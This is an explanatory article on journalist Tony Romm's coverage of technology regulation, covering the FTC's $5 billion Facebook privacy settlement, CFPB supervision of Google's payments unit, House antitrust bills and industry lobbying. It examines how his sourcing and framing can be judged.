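# Tony Romm's reporting on technology regulation and the politics of AI policy

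## Tony Romm's career and what a technology policy reporter covers

Tony Romm is an American journalist who has covered economic policy for The New York Times since March 2025. Before turning to economics, he spent more than ten years reporting on how Washington deals with technology companies, first at the political news organisation Politico, then at the technology news site Recode and at The Washington Post.

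That earlier work bears on AI policy because lawmakers are now having many of the same arguments, including whether an agency can make a very large company keep its promises, how much companies shape the rules that bind them, whether Congress may override the states, and who ends up paying. Romm covered those disputes when they concerned social networks, search engines and broadband. He now covers economic policy and is not an AI reporter, but he writes about AI when it affects the economy, as in a January 2026 story about electricity bills.

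A technology policy reporter writes about companies such as Facebook and Google but seldom about their products. The reporter covers members of Congress, White House officials, company lobbyists and the staff of a few agencies. The agencies that come up most often are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet providers. Stories draw on hearings, draft rules, lawsuits, lobbying disclosures and conversations with officials who speak anonymously.

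### From Politico to The New York Times

Romm studied journalism and international relations at American University in Washington. He then spent roughly seven years at Politico, where he helped launch the daily newsletter Morning Tech and later became a senior technology reporter. These details come from a memo by Post editors that Roush (2018) reprinted in *Washington Post hires Recode's Romm to cover tech* on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Editors write such memos to welcome a colleague, so they are good evidence for titles and dates but not for the quality of anyone's work.

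Romm was senior editor for policy and politics at Recode, but the editors gave no date for his move there. His byline still appeared in Politico in June 2016, and by the spring of 2017 he was interviewing people for Recode. He started at the Post on 20 February 2018, so he spent about ten to twenty months at Recode.

Romm covered technology policy at the Post until the summer of 2021, when he became an economic policy reporter. His editors listed the exclusives they valued most in a memo about the move, which Roush (2021) published as *Romm named economic policy reporter at Washington Post*. The list included the FTC's investigation of Facebook's privacy failures, federal and state antitrust inquiries into Facebook and Google, and the secretive use of automated text messages in the 2020 presidential campaign. Romm had already started helping to cover the economic damage of the pandemic in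 2020, while still contributing to technology stories such as Twitter's ban of Donald Trump in January 2021.

From July 2021, Romm covered economic policy in Congress, including the infrastructure bill and President Biden's Build Back Better Act. In April 2023, the Post created a position for him on the economics team as Washington accountability reporter. The editors wanted him to cover what happens after Congress passes a bill and the president signs it, according to Roush (2023), *Washington Post’s Romm joining economics team*. The Times hired him as economic policy correspondent, starting 10 March 2025, according to the memo in Roush (2025), *NY Times hires Romm to cover economic policy*.

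### What a daily policy newsletter does

Morning Tech is a briefing for people who work on technology policy. It reaches subscribers at about six o'clock every weekday morning, according to an interview with one of Romm's successors by the UNC Center on Technology Policy, a university research group. Politico sells much of its policy coverage to professionals through Politico Pro, whose editor called the newsletter a "daily must read briefing on technology policy" in a memo printed in *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2019).

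An issue from 6 February 2024, long after Romm had left, illustrates the format. Politico's *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (2024) went out at 5:45 a.m. and credited three colleagues with helping. The lead item, labelled "Driving the day", was about two House subcommittees meeting that day to discuss how federal agencies could support AI research. A copy is on the Senate website of John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, which is a small clue to who reads it.

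A congressional aide or a company's lobbyist can learn from such an item at breakfast which hearing to watch, who is speaking and what everyone else in the field will have read by nine. Readers get little testing of the speakers' claims, because the next issue is due in 24 hours. The Post later started a rival, The Technology 202, and its editor pitched it in similar terms, as a daily resource for decoding relations between policymakers and the industry, according to Talking Biz News.

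Writing a newsletter also keeps a reporter in daily contact with the people who know things first, which is presumably one reason reporters who start on newsletters often go on to break news.

### Scoops from people who will not be named

In June 2016 Romm reported in Politico that Apple had told Republican leaders it would give no money or equipment to the party's convention in Cleveland because of Donald Trump's remarks about women, immigrants and minorities. MacDailyNews' *Apple refuses to aid 2016 GOP presidential convention over Trump comments* (2016) reproduces the key passage. Romm cited two people familiar with Apple's plans, and Apple declined to comment. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had said they would give the convention some support.

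Whether Apple donated would come out sooner or later, but the report's claim about why it declined is harder to check, and readers have to rely on the two sources and on Romm's judgement of them. Other outlets picked up the story within days without adding much evidence of their own. Fortune (2016) attributed the news to Politico, got the same refusal to comment from Apple, and added that each party's convention had received about $140,000 worth of Apple technology in 2008. Because Fortune relied on Politico's reporting for the claim, its article is not independent corroboration.

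Romm's coverage of net neutrality in the spring of 2017 drew on both unnamed sources and public actions. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing a competitor's service. The FCC had adopted strict net neutrality rules under President Obama, and its new Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted to replace them but had not published a plan. According to summaries on the *Tony Romm* page of the Benton Institute, a broadband policy nonprofit, Romm reported from unnamed sources that Pai's draft would only require providers such as AT&T and Comcast to promise in writing not to block web pages or slow rivals' traffic.

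He then followed the reaction. The Internet Association, which lobbied for Facebook, Google and Twitter, told the FCC privately that the existing rules should stay. Pai travelled to Silicon Valley on 17 April and met executives from Facebook, Oracle and Intel, but gave no details when asked about the trip at a press conference three days later. Romm used a federal disclosure form to report that the streaming company Roku had hired its first Washington lobbyists. Unlike that public form, the draft plan was available only to a small circle. The people who described it to Romm may have wanted to stop it or to find out how badly companies would take it, but the summaries don't show which.

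### An investigation: "Wired to fail"

Romm worked at a very different pace on *Wired to fail* (2015), which is about the Rural Utilities Service, a small agency in the Department of Agriculture. The agency received several billion dollars from the 2009 economic stimulus to bring broadband to rural areas. In 2011 its administrator announced $3.5 billion in awards and promised they would connect nearly 7 million rural Americans.

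Romm compared that promise with the agency's own records. The agency had approved 297 infrastructure projects but cancelled 42 of them, withdrawing more than $300 million before paying any of it out. The full list became public only after Politico filed a Freedom of Information Act request. Two months before the deadline, about 150 other projects had not drawn all their money, so $277 million could go back to the Treasury.

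Internal documents described one case, a $66 million fibre network in Lake County, Minnesota. The agency approved and funded the network despite having identified "several items of risk" beforehand. County officials had not allowed properly for burying cable through a Minnesota winter, and they lacked permission to hang lines on the electric utilities' poles. In late 2014, with these problems causing delays, the agency temporarily stopped the funding, and the county had to put in $15 million of local taxes. By May 2015 the network had 300 to 400 subscribers in an area of about 16,000 residents.

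Romm's article included responses from the people he criticised. The former administrator refused repeated interview requests but sent a statement that the vast bulk of projects had met their goal. His latest successor also declined to be interviewed and pointed out that no stimulus project had defaulted. Telecompetitor, a telecoms trade publication, called the article scathing but apparently heavily researched. Three years later, the full text appeared among the documents for a House hearing.

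The article also illustrates framing, the choice of which harm, actors and causes to put first in a story. Under the headline, Politico told readers that the agency had "mishandled several billion dollars". Romm could show that roughly $580 million, about a sixth of the awards, had been cancelled or was at risk. The larger claim rests instead on the agency's failure to collect data that would show whether the rest of the money reached people without service. An investigator at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told Romm that nobody really knew what had become of it. That is a serious finding, but it is not quite the same as showing that the agency mishandled the money.

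The agency missed by a wide margin, but the piece also makes the shortfall look bigger than it was by comparing residents with homes. Romm set the promised 7 million residents against a revised number "in the hundreds of thousands". That number was a forecast of 728,000 homes, or about 1.8 million people at the usual two and a half per household.

### Covid Money Trail

Seven years later, Romm asked the same kind of question about a much larger sum in Covid Money Trail, a Post series on what became of the roughly $5 trillion that Congress approved in response to the pandemic. According to the 2023 memo in Roush, he conceived the series and led it through 2022.

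One instalment, *‘A magnet for rip-off artists’* (Romm and Torbati, 2022), dealt with fraud in unemployment insurance. The Washington Post story opened with a custodian in the capital who received a letter awarding her benefits she had never applied for, because somebody had used her identity. The $163 billion figure attached to the story was the Labor Department inspector general's estimate of all overpayments, which included honest mistakes in paying people who were truly out of work as well as fraud. The estimate did not establish how much of the total was fraud.

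The series covered governments and companies as well as individual criminals. A review of the year's findings, which the Sun Journal reprinted from the Post in December 2022, described state and local governments that had spent relief money on a golf course in Florida and on border enforcement in Texas. It also described telecoms companies that raised prices or cut services while collecting federal aid meant to keep poor households online. Much of the article was about the auditors. After the 2009 stimulus, Congress gave about $175 million to a board that tracked the spending. The board's successor got about $120 million to track six times as much money.

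The technology and economic beats overlap, and Romm kept covering many of the same subjects after he changed desks. His story on the internet subsidies, which later entries in the Benton Institute's *Tony Romm* archive summarise, concerned companies he had covered for years. So did his later work on telecoms lobbying against price caps in a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

### Inferring a reporter's views

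None of these articles is an opinion column. American newspapers expect their news reporters to keep their politics out of their copy. Readers therefore have to infer Romm's views on regulation from which stories he chose, whom he quoted, and what he put at the top, each of which is weaker evidence than it looks.

Editors assign beats, and they usually write the headlines. A byline may be shared, as with the unemployment story, or missing, as in the Sun Journal's copy of the year-end review. That copy is evidence of the series but not of Romm's own prose. Archives can also give a skewed picture of a reporter's work. The Benton Institute collects articles on communications policy, so a reader who knew Romm only from its pages would take him for a broadband specialist.

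Word choice is also an unreliable guide to a reporter's own views. In the Benton Institute's summary of one net neutrality story, internet providers might "escape tough regulation", which sounds like disapproval of Pai's plan. In the next sentence, the Obama administration had "imposed" strict rules, which is how an opponent of the rules might put it. Both phrases are ordinary Washington shorthand. Romm also reported the Internet Association's view that the rules should stay, but that is evidence only of what the association wanted, however prominently the view appears.

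"Wired to fail" shows that a harsh story can reveal little about its author's politics. A Republican who thought the stimulus wasteful could find support in it, and Romm quoted one, Greg Walden of Oregon, who had wanted the government to map the gaps in coverage before spending anything. But Romm gave as much room to Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, who complained that the agency lent too little and was too risk-averse. The article is compatible with wanting a bigger broadband programme, a smaller one, or the same one with competent management.

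Repetition over many years, under different editors, is better evidence. At Politico in 2015, Romm was asking where federal money had gone, eight years before the Post wrote that question into a job description, and he proposed the pandemic series himself. He seems to care whether laws do what their sponsors promised. The articles do not show whether he thinks Congress should have passed those laws.

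## Enforcement: Facebook's privacy promises and Google's payment business

American regulators often settle a case with a consent order, a binding agreement in which the company promises to change its conduct. The company may pay very little when it signs, but the regulator can seek fines if it later breaks the order. Romm spent much of 2018 and 2019 reporting on one such promise, which Facebook had made to the FTC in 2011.

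### What Facebook promised

The FTC had accused Facebook of deceiving its users by making some of their information public, such as their friend lists, without asking them first, and by sharing personal information with advertisers after promising not to. Under the settlement, which the FTC announced in November 2011 and finalized in August 2012, Facebook had to get users' permission before sharing their data more widely than their privacy settings allowed. It also could not mislead them about privacy, and it had to accept outside privacy audits for 20 years.

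Facebook paid no fine under its deal with the FTC. Agency staff had drafted a clause requiring it to pay money, with "xxx" in place of the amount. An early draft also named Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as a party to the order, which would have exposed him to fines for later breaches. The FTC dropped both ideas before it announced the deal. The Post obtained the drafts through a Freedom of Information Act request, and Romm used them in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg under close scrutiny in federal privacy probe* (2019), which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Federal Facebook investigation could hold Zuckerberg accountable on privacy, sources say* (2019).

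### How Cambridge Analytica got the data

In 2014 a psychology professor, Aleksandr Kogan, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 270,000 people downloaded it and gave it permission to use their data. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, including their likes, locations and political affiliations, so Kogan's app collected data on up to 87 million people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

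Facebook's rules allowed Kogan to collect the data, but he broke them by passing it on. Hundreds of other developers had used the same access. If that access violated the 2011 order, so did Facebook's ordinary way of working with developers.

Two former officials who had helped write the FTC's order thought Facebook might have violated it. In *Facebook may have violated FTC privacy deal, say former federal officials*, published on 18 March 2018, Timberg and Romm (2018) quoted David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, and Jessica Rich, who had led its first Facebook investigation. Vladeck said the episode raised "serious questions about compliance", and Rich listed several provisions that Facebook might have broken. The company replied that it had respected "the privacy settings that people had in place".

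Both former officials spoke on the record, so readers could judge their expertise and their interests. Few people knew the order better, but they had an obvious stake in seeing their own work taken seriously, and neither had yet seen the evidence from inside Facebook. The story also included criticism of the FTC from Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that had pressed for the original case. He blamed the scandal on the agency's failure to enforce the order. The FTC confirmed later that month that it was investigating Facebook.

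Zuckerberg testified before two Senate committees on 10 April and a House committee the next day. KQED later quoted him telling lawmakers, "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry." Romm's coverage around the hearings repeatedly discussed the order. Two days before the first hearing, Timberg and Romm (2018), in *Facebook could face record fine, say former FTC officials*, treated the FTC's credibility as at stake along with Facebook's. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told them the FTC's privacy programme would suffer badly if the agency did not back up its promises to enforce.

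When Romm returned to the testimony a year later, he set Zuckerberg's statement that he was responsible for what happened at Facebook beside his claim that the company had not violated the consent decree. Zuckerberg could apologize to Congress without incurring a fine, but conceding a breach of the order could have cost billions.

### Why nobody expected a trillion-dollar fine

Vladeck put the maximum penalty at $40,000 per violation. Counting each affected account as one violation gives:

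87,000,000 accounts × $40,000 = $3.48 trillion

Counting only the 71 million Americans affected, the total is still $2.84 trillion. The full figure for all 87 million accounts, $3.48 trillion, is about 62 times Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. The $5 billion the company eventually agreed to pay was roughly one seven-hundredth of that full figure, or $57 per account.

The multiplication is correct, but it depends on what counts as a violation. Facebook's lawyers could have argued that a misleading settings page was one violation, however many people it misled. The FTC would have needed 125,000 violations at $40,000 each to reach $5 billion. The multiplication also gives only the maximum penalty, and the agency had never come near such sums. Its largest penalty for breaking a privacy order was the $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012, and its largest civil penalty of any kind was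 $168 million, against the satellite television company DISH Network.

Timberg and Romm mentioned a possible fine in the trillions of dollars, but they also reported Vladeck's view that such a fine was unlikely. In their April story, he predicted a fine of $1 billion or more, which turned out to be rather cautious.

### Reporting on the settlement talks

The FTC's investigation was confidential, so most of what the public learned about it over the next year came from unnamed sources. On 18 January 2019, Romm and Elizabeth Dwoskin cited three such sources in a Post story reporting that the five commissioners had discussed a record fine. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *U.S. regulators consider slapping Facebook with a record-setting fine, sources say* (2019). Four weeks later, Romm reported that the FTC and Facebook were negotiating a fine of several billion dollars. This time Facebook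 confirmed the talks but not the amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' copy of the story, *The U.S. and Facebook are negotiating a record fine* (2019).

In April he reported that the FTC was considering closer oversight of Zuckerberg himself. One idea was to make him or other executives certify the company's privacy practices to its board. A single source said Facebook had "fought fiercely" to protect him.

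Most of this held up. The fine was a record and ran to billions of dollars, and Zuckerberg did have to certify Facebook's compliance, although to the FTC. The claim about protecting him had looked the weakest, but James Kohm, an FTC enforcement official, later supported it. He said that shielding Zuckerberg had been very important to Facebook and that the company had offered more money to do it, according to Sludge (2019). The Sludge article is an opinion piece that calls the arrangement a bribe, a description Kohm's remarks don't support. The FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, said the agency had so many documents that it did not need Zuckerberg's testimony.

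Other claims are much harder to check. Days before the settlement, the Post reported that the FTC had at first considered a fine of tens of billions of dollars and more direct liability for Zuckerberg. Facebook thought it should pay less than $1 billion, according to The Week's summary, *The FTC reportedly considered fining Facebook 'tens of billions of dollars'*. The Post's article, which the Daily Herald reprinted, drew on ten people familiar with the investigation, but readers could not tell how many of them knew about the larger figure, or whether the commissioners would ever have voted for it or it was just an opening bid. Someone at the agency who thought $5 billion too little and someone at Facebook who wanted it to look like a hard-won compromise would both have had a reason to mention the larger figure.

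Through another open-records request, the Post obtained a white paper that Facebook's lawyers had written on 28 February 2019. They argued that the company had neither harmed consumers nor profited from mishandling their data, and that it would win in court, according to a later Post report in the Daily Herald. So the unnamed sources had been right about Facebook's confidence, or at least its negotiating position. Roush (2025), in *Washington Post’s Romm departing for new opportunity*, credits Romm with breaking stories about Facebook's fight against the fine.

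Publishing before the decision also let critics respond while the commissioners could still change the terms. In the April story, Vladeck and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for an order that would hold Zuckerberg personally liable, but they did not get one.

### The $5 billion settlement and the dissents

The FTC (2019) announced the settlement on 24 July 2019. In its complaint, the agency alleged that Facebook's privacy settings were misleading, which challenged the company's main defence that it had respected people's settings. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page explaining that friends' apps could collect a user's data. Those apps could still collect data from someone who chose the most restrictive sharing option, unless that person also found a separate page for apps and opted out there. Facebook said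 in April 2014 that it would end this access, but the FTC alleged that some developers kept it until at least June 2018.

The company did not admit wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court tested either side's account.

The new order runs for 20 years. It requires Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy effects of every new or modified product, and report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. Zuckerberg has to certify compliance every quarter and every year, and he risks civil and criminal penalties if a certification is false. Unlike the early draft in 2011, the new order does not make him a party.

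The commissioners approved the deal by three to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the two Democrats who voted against it, blamed Facebook's violations on its business model of using people's behaviour to target advertising, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019). On that view, neither a fine nor a committee would remove the cause. He also said in an interview on KQED's site that the agency had traded away scrutiny of Zuckerberg "for a higher fine", none of which would go to Facebook's users. The money went to the Treasury, as the law requires.

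The FTC pointed out that the penalty was almost 20 times the biggest previous privacy or data security penalty anywhere in the world. But it was also 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or about a month's sales, and MPR News (2019) judged that it would have little effect on the company. Before the deal was final, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had called a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion "a bargain", according to *US regulators under scrutiny as they look to punish Facebook*.

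Romm's story that day ran under a headline calling the fine a "stunning rebuke", but he also reported that Facebook had not admitted guilt and that the Democratic commissioners had wanted to sue, as quoted in *FTC announces $5B fine against Facebook for repeated privacy violations* (2019). He had noted in February that suing carried a risk for the agency too, because a judge would have examined how much authority it had over technology companies. The critics had a stronger case about Zuckerberg. By Kohm's account, Facebook paid extra to protect him, which suggests that the company feared his testimony more than a somewhat larger fine.

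### Google's payment business

Chopra later became director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. There he tried to put Google's payment business under the bureau's supervision, a step that did not require Google to have broken a promise or a law. On 14 November 2024 Romm reported in the Post that the bureau had taken steps toward supervising Google. He cited two unnamed people and wrote that Google had resisted during months of secretive talks, according to a Reuters summary in NDTV's *US Taking Steps To Put Google Under Federal Supervision, Report Says*. The bureau and Google's parent company, Alphabet, declined to comment.

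A supervised company has to send the bureau reports and let its examiners in. Supervision brings no fine or finding of wrongdoing, and the bureau needs only "reasonable cause" to conclude that a company's conduct poses risks to consumers. In CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2024), published on 6 December, Chopra identified two such risks. Google Payment Corporation, the subsidiary that handled the payments, appeared to investigate disputed transfers poorly and to do too little to prevent fraud. One customer had paid $200 for shoes that never came and could not get the money back, although Google had refunded another customer cheated by the same seller.

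Google sued the same day. Google Payment Corporation's *Complaint* (2024) objected that the service, which let people send each other money, had closed in June, and that the bureau had described just 26 unverified complaints from a period in which customers made millions of payments. Chopra had answered the first point in the order. He argued that the law covers a company that "has engaged" in risky conduct, and that a company could otherwise escape supervision by dropping a product and bringing it back later. Twenty-six complaints would be thin evidence that Google had broken the law, but the bureau was claiming less than that, and it conceded that it might never carry out an examination. The dispute was over how little evidence the bureau needed to supervise Google.

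According to the lawsuit, Chopra had issued the order on 8 November, six days before Romm's story came out, so the bureau had already made its decision and had only to publish it. Google alleged that somebody had told the media about the coming publication while the company was still barred from discussing the order. The complaint does not name Romm or the Post, and Google made the allegation "on information and belief", meaning that it did not claim direct knowledge. If the allegation is right, Google's refusal to comment was not entirely a choice. Readers in November could not have known that, or whether the story's two sources worked for the bureau, Google or neither.

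Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the move an "eleventh-hour play" in *CFPB Moves To Put Google Under Federal Supervision* (Chamber of Progress, 2024), published on the day of Romm's report. Trump had just won the election. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director under Trump, cancelled the order after six months, on 7 May 2025. His notice, CFPB's *Withdrawal of Supervisory Designation* (2025), describes supervising a discontinued product as an "unwarranted use" of the bureau's powers and resources. Vought could cancel Chopra's order himself, whereas Facebook's settlement had gone to a federal judge for approval.

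Google dropped its lawsuit, and a spokesman told Axios (2025) that the product had "never posed any risks". The court dismissed the case without prejudice, so Google can sue again, according to Orrick's *District court dismisses case on CFPB’s supervision of tech company* (2025). No judge ruled on whether the bureau can supervise a company because of a product it no longer sells.

Two days after the withdrawal, Trump also signed a measure overturning a broader rule that would have let the bureau inspect payment apps handling more than 50 million transactions a year, as Payments Dive reported. In August the bureau proposed using the kind of supervision it had tried on Google only for conduct with a "high likelihood of significant harm to consumers", according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Seeks to Narrow Scrutiny of Nonbanks After Google Fight* (2025).

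The next month the CFPB moved to scrap the rule that made a company's supervision public if the company contested it, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Set to Eliminate Rule Used to Target Google for Supervision* (2025). Financial technology companies had called that publicity unfair. Without the rule, the public will presumably learn of such disputes only if the company sues or someone tells a reporter.

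## Market power, lobbying and online speech

Regulators used powers they already had in the Facebook and Google cases. Many members of Congress wanted to give them new ones, and came fairly close between 2019 and 2022. Romm covered much of that effort, as well as the money companies spent opposing it.

### The House antitrust inquiry

A company has market power if it can raise prices or impose worse terms without losing many customers. American antitrust law allows a company to have market power but not to acquire or keep it by unfair means. This rule is hard to apply to online services. Many are free to use, so price is a poor measure of market power, and a company that runs a marketplace may also sell in it.

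In 2019 the House antitrust subcommittee, chaired by the Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, began investigating whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had abused their market power. It questioned the four chief executives by video for nearly six hours on 29 July 2020. Romm and Cat Zakrzewski wrote the Post's story about the hearing, according to the blogger JL (2020), and the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted it.

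The most damaging evidence came from the companies' own files. Jerrold Nadler, the Democratic chair of the full Judiciary Committee, cited a 2012 message in which Mark Zuckerberg apparently wrote that he wanted to buy Instagram because it could "meaningfully hurt us". Buying a competitor to get rid of it can break the law, so his motive mattered. Zuckerberg told the committee that Facebook competed hard and fairly.

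Amazon had told Congress that it did not use data from independent sellers on its site to help its own products. Jeff Bezos now said only that a policy forbade this, and that he could not guarantee nobody had broken it. Tim Cook said Apple had never sought to raise its commission of up to 30% on app sales. Lawmakers then produced a 2011 document in which one of his executives, Eddy Cue, proposed charging developers more. The document is awkward for Cook, though it shows a proposal rather than a company decision.

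Romm and Zakrzewski opened the story by writing that both Democrats and Republicans depicted the executives as using market power to crush competitors. Further down, they reported that Republicans had largely used their time to accuse the companies of censoring conservatives. The two parties were angry mostly about different things, so the opening made them sound closer to agreeing on a law than they were.

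The subcommittee's report came out on 6 October 2020. It ran to 449 pages, and Republicans largely shunned it, according to Fortune (2020). The investigators called Facebook and Google monopolies and concluded that Amazon and Apple had "monopoly power" over the smaller businesses that depended on their marketplaces.

In a story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google engaged in anti-competitive tactics, House investigation finds* (2020), Romm, Zakrzewski and Rachel Lerman wrote that the House had "stopped short" of calling for a breakup of any of the companies. In its headline that day, which Google News listed near theirs, The New York Times reported that lawmakers were urging breakups. The two accounts would have given readers rather different ideas of how radical the report was, but both are defensible. The investigators proposed laws that could force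 a company to separate its businesses, but did not ask the government to split up any particular company.

Only Amazon had replied when the Post published its story. It called the proposals "fringe" and rejected the presumption that a company could succeed only by behaving anticompetitively. Apple then said it "vehemently disagrees" with the conclusions, and Google complained of "outdated and inaccurate allegations from commercial rivals", as the Columbia Journalism Review recorded. Google was right that some of the evidence came from competitors, who had supplied complaints, but the Instagram emails came from Facebook. The Post's stories disclosed that Bezos owned the newspaper.

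### How the bills died

Two of the bills from the inquiry threatened the companies most. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. The Open App Markets Act would have required Apple and Google to allow rival app stores on their phones. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the app store bill 20 to 2 in February 2022, as one of its sponsors noted in a speech that December (Blackburn (2022), in *Open App Markets Act*).

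Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Supporters' last hope was the $1.7 trillion spending bill at the end of the year, which Congress had to pass to keep the government running. Its negotiators left both out but included higher fees for reviewing large mergers and a measure that let states choose the court for their antitrust cases, according to The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill*.

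In his account of the app store bill's exclusion, Romm relied on one source for the role of Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. TIME's *Schumer Kills Bills Big Tech Feared Most* (2022) blamed Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, who decided what the Senate voted on. Schumer had been promising colleagues a vote since May. He said he was still looking for enough support, but Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said more than 20 Republicans were ready to vote for the package. With most Democrats, that would have been more than enough to overcome a filibuster, but Grassley's count can't be checked because the vote never happened.

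Staff members told TIME that Schumer blamed McConnell's objections when he spoke to Democrats, and that McConnell told Republicans the opposite. If they were right, someone close to the talks could have misled a reporter by repeating in good faith what a party leader said. A second source from the same party might only have repeated the same story. TIME's account also has a weakness, since it came largely from people who had just lost and were angry with Schumer. Schumer told the magazine that he supported the bills and would keep working on them.

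He did get the antitrust agencies an extra $85 million, and congressional staff expected the merger fees to bring in roughly $1.4 billion more over ten years. The agencies gained more money to enforce existing law, though this was not the gain the House investigators had asked for.

Senators reintroduced the app store bill in June 2025, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal, Lee, Klobuchar, and Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). A year later Grassley and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced a reworked version of the other bill. *Apple Criticizes U.S. Antitrust Bill That Targets the App Store* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that it would apply to platforms that have average revenue of at least $175 billion a year and reach about a third of American users. Apple said the bill would weaken privacy, security and child safety. The bill's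 sponsors said platforms could still act to prevent fraud and protect users.

### Half a billion dollars of lobbying

Lobbying means paid efforts to influence lawmakers and officials. American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Each report lists the issues the lobbyists raised but gives a single total, so readers can't tell what a company spent on a particular bill.

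In January 2020, Romm added up these filings in *Tech Giants Spent Nearly $500 Million On Lobbying In DC Region*, using data from the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that tracks money in politics. The total covered seven companies from 2010 to 2019. Google accounted for about $150 million, Facebook for almost $81 million and Amazon for nearly $80 million. Apple, Microsoft, Twitter and Uber made up the rest.

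The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted the story with the figures for 2019:

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | nearly $17 million |
| Amazon | about $17 million |
| Google | over $12 million |
| Microsoft | more than $10 million |
| Apple | more than $7 million |
| Uber | $2.3 million |
| Twitter | $1.48 million |

Amazon said it advocated on issues that mattered to its customers, employees and policymakers. The other six declined to comment.

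These sums are large by Washington standards but small for the companies. Facebook's lobbying over the whole decade cost about a sixtieth of its $5 billion privacy penalty. It was probably well worth the money if it had even a slight chance of preventing a serious law.

Romm wrote that Congress had passed no new laws to limit the industry, which "some critics attribute in part" to lobbying. His caution is warranted, because Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no rich company opposes. The companies also spent more as lawmakers threatened them more, so rising spending may reflect political trouble as much as influence. By Facebook's record year, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner saw potential for "fairly dramatic action" against the industry.

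Romm's story contains a good counterexample to judging influence by spending. Apple spent less than half as much on lobbying as Facebook or Amazon in 2019, but Romm described its lobbying as especially effective because its chief executive, Tim Cook, had a close relationship with President Trump, which spending disclosures don't measure.

Other lobbying totals depend on what they include. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta (formerly Facebook) and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). In *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web*, Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher laws, puts the industry's spending since 2020 at over a billion dollars. That total includes trade associations and nonprofits that lobby for the companies, but excludes lobbying of state governments and money that goes to think tanks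 and universities.

### Campaign money and borrowed voices

Campaign contributions are separate from lobbying and go to candidates, parties and political committees. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so they set up political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from employees. Lobbyists also give their own money. In the 2020 elections, technology PACs and lobbyists gave about $3.2 million to the members of Congress who oversee privacy and antitrust, and 94% of those members received some, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech, Big Cash*.

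The second figure explains little, because if nearly everyone took the money, taking it can't be what separated the bills' supporters from their opponents. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also counted lobbyists' gifts as technology money, even though some of the lobbyists presumably had other clients.

The public learns least about advocacy groups, which don't have to name their donors. In June 2020 the Post described how one of these groups worked, in a story the Daily Herald reprinted as *Amazon, Facebook and Google turn to deep network of political allies*. The reprint has no byline, so Romm may not have written the story.

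David Espinoza, a bootmaker in Phoenix, published an opinion article in 2019 criticising the states that were investigating Google. The Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small businesses and counts Amazon, Facebook and Google as partners, had written most of it. The article did not mention the council's role. Espinoza told the Post that he still supported Google, whose advertising tools had brought him customers, but had not known of Google's connection to the council.

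The council's president, Jake Ward, said it represented thousands of small businesses and did not work for the technology giants. During the pandemic, the council sent the governor of Texas a letter with 200 signatures, asking him not to penalise those companies at that time. The signatories, fewer than 2% of the council's more than 10,000 members, may well have been sincere, but the letter doesn't show what the other members thought.

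The National Taxpayers Union, a conservative group that had received money from Amazon and Google, commissioned a poll in states that were investigating the companies. Voters said they would rather their attorneys general worked on other problems, such as opioid addiction. The group's president would not discuss donors and said it had worked on competition issues for decades. The group later set up a coalition of more than a dozen right-leaning groups to oppose the antitrust bills, according to The Spokesman-Review.

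The companies' opponents used similar methods. The Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that published research critical of Google and Amazon, did not list its backers either. It had courted Google's critics, including the software company Oracle.

### Lobbying over broadband prices

Romm used a better method of tracing influence in an April 2024 story about telecoms companies for the Post. He compared what state officials had planned with what the companies asked for and what the officials then did. The Benton Institute lists the story under his name, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted it.

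The 2021 infrastructure law set aside $42.45 billion to build networks for about 8.5 million homes and small businesses without modern internet access, or about $5,000 for each. The states would distribute the money, and the companies they chose had to offer poorer customers an affordable plan. The Biden administration suggested a price of no more than $30 a month but let states propose something else.

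Virginia planned to use the $30 figure but dropped the idea after AT&T hinted that it might sue. Verizon told New York that price caps could discourage companies from taking part, and the state settled on a maximum of $65 for low-income customers, more than twice the federal suggestion. South Carolina and Tennessee also weakened their proposals after cable and internet companies objected.

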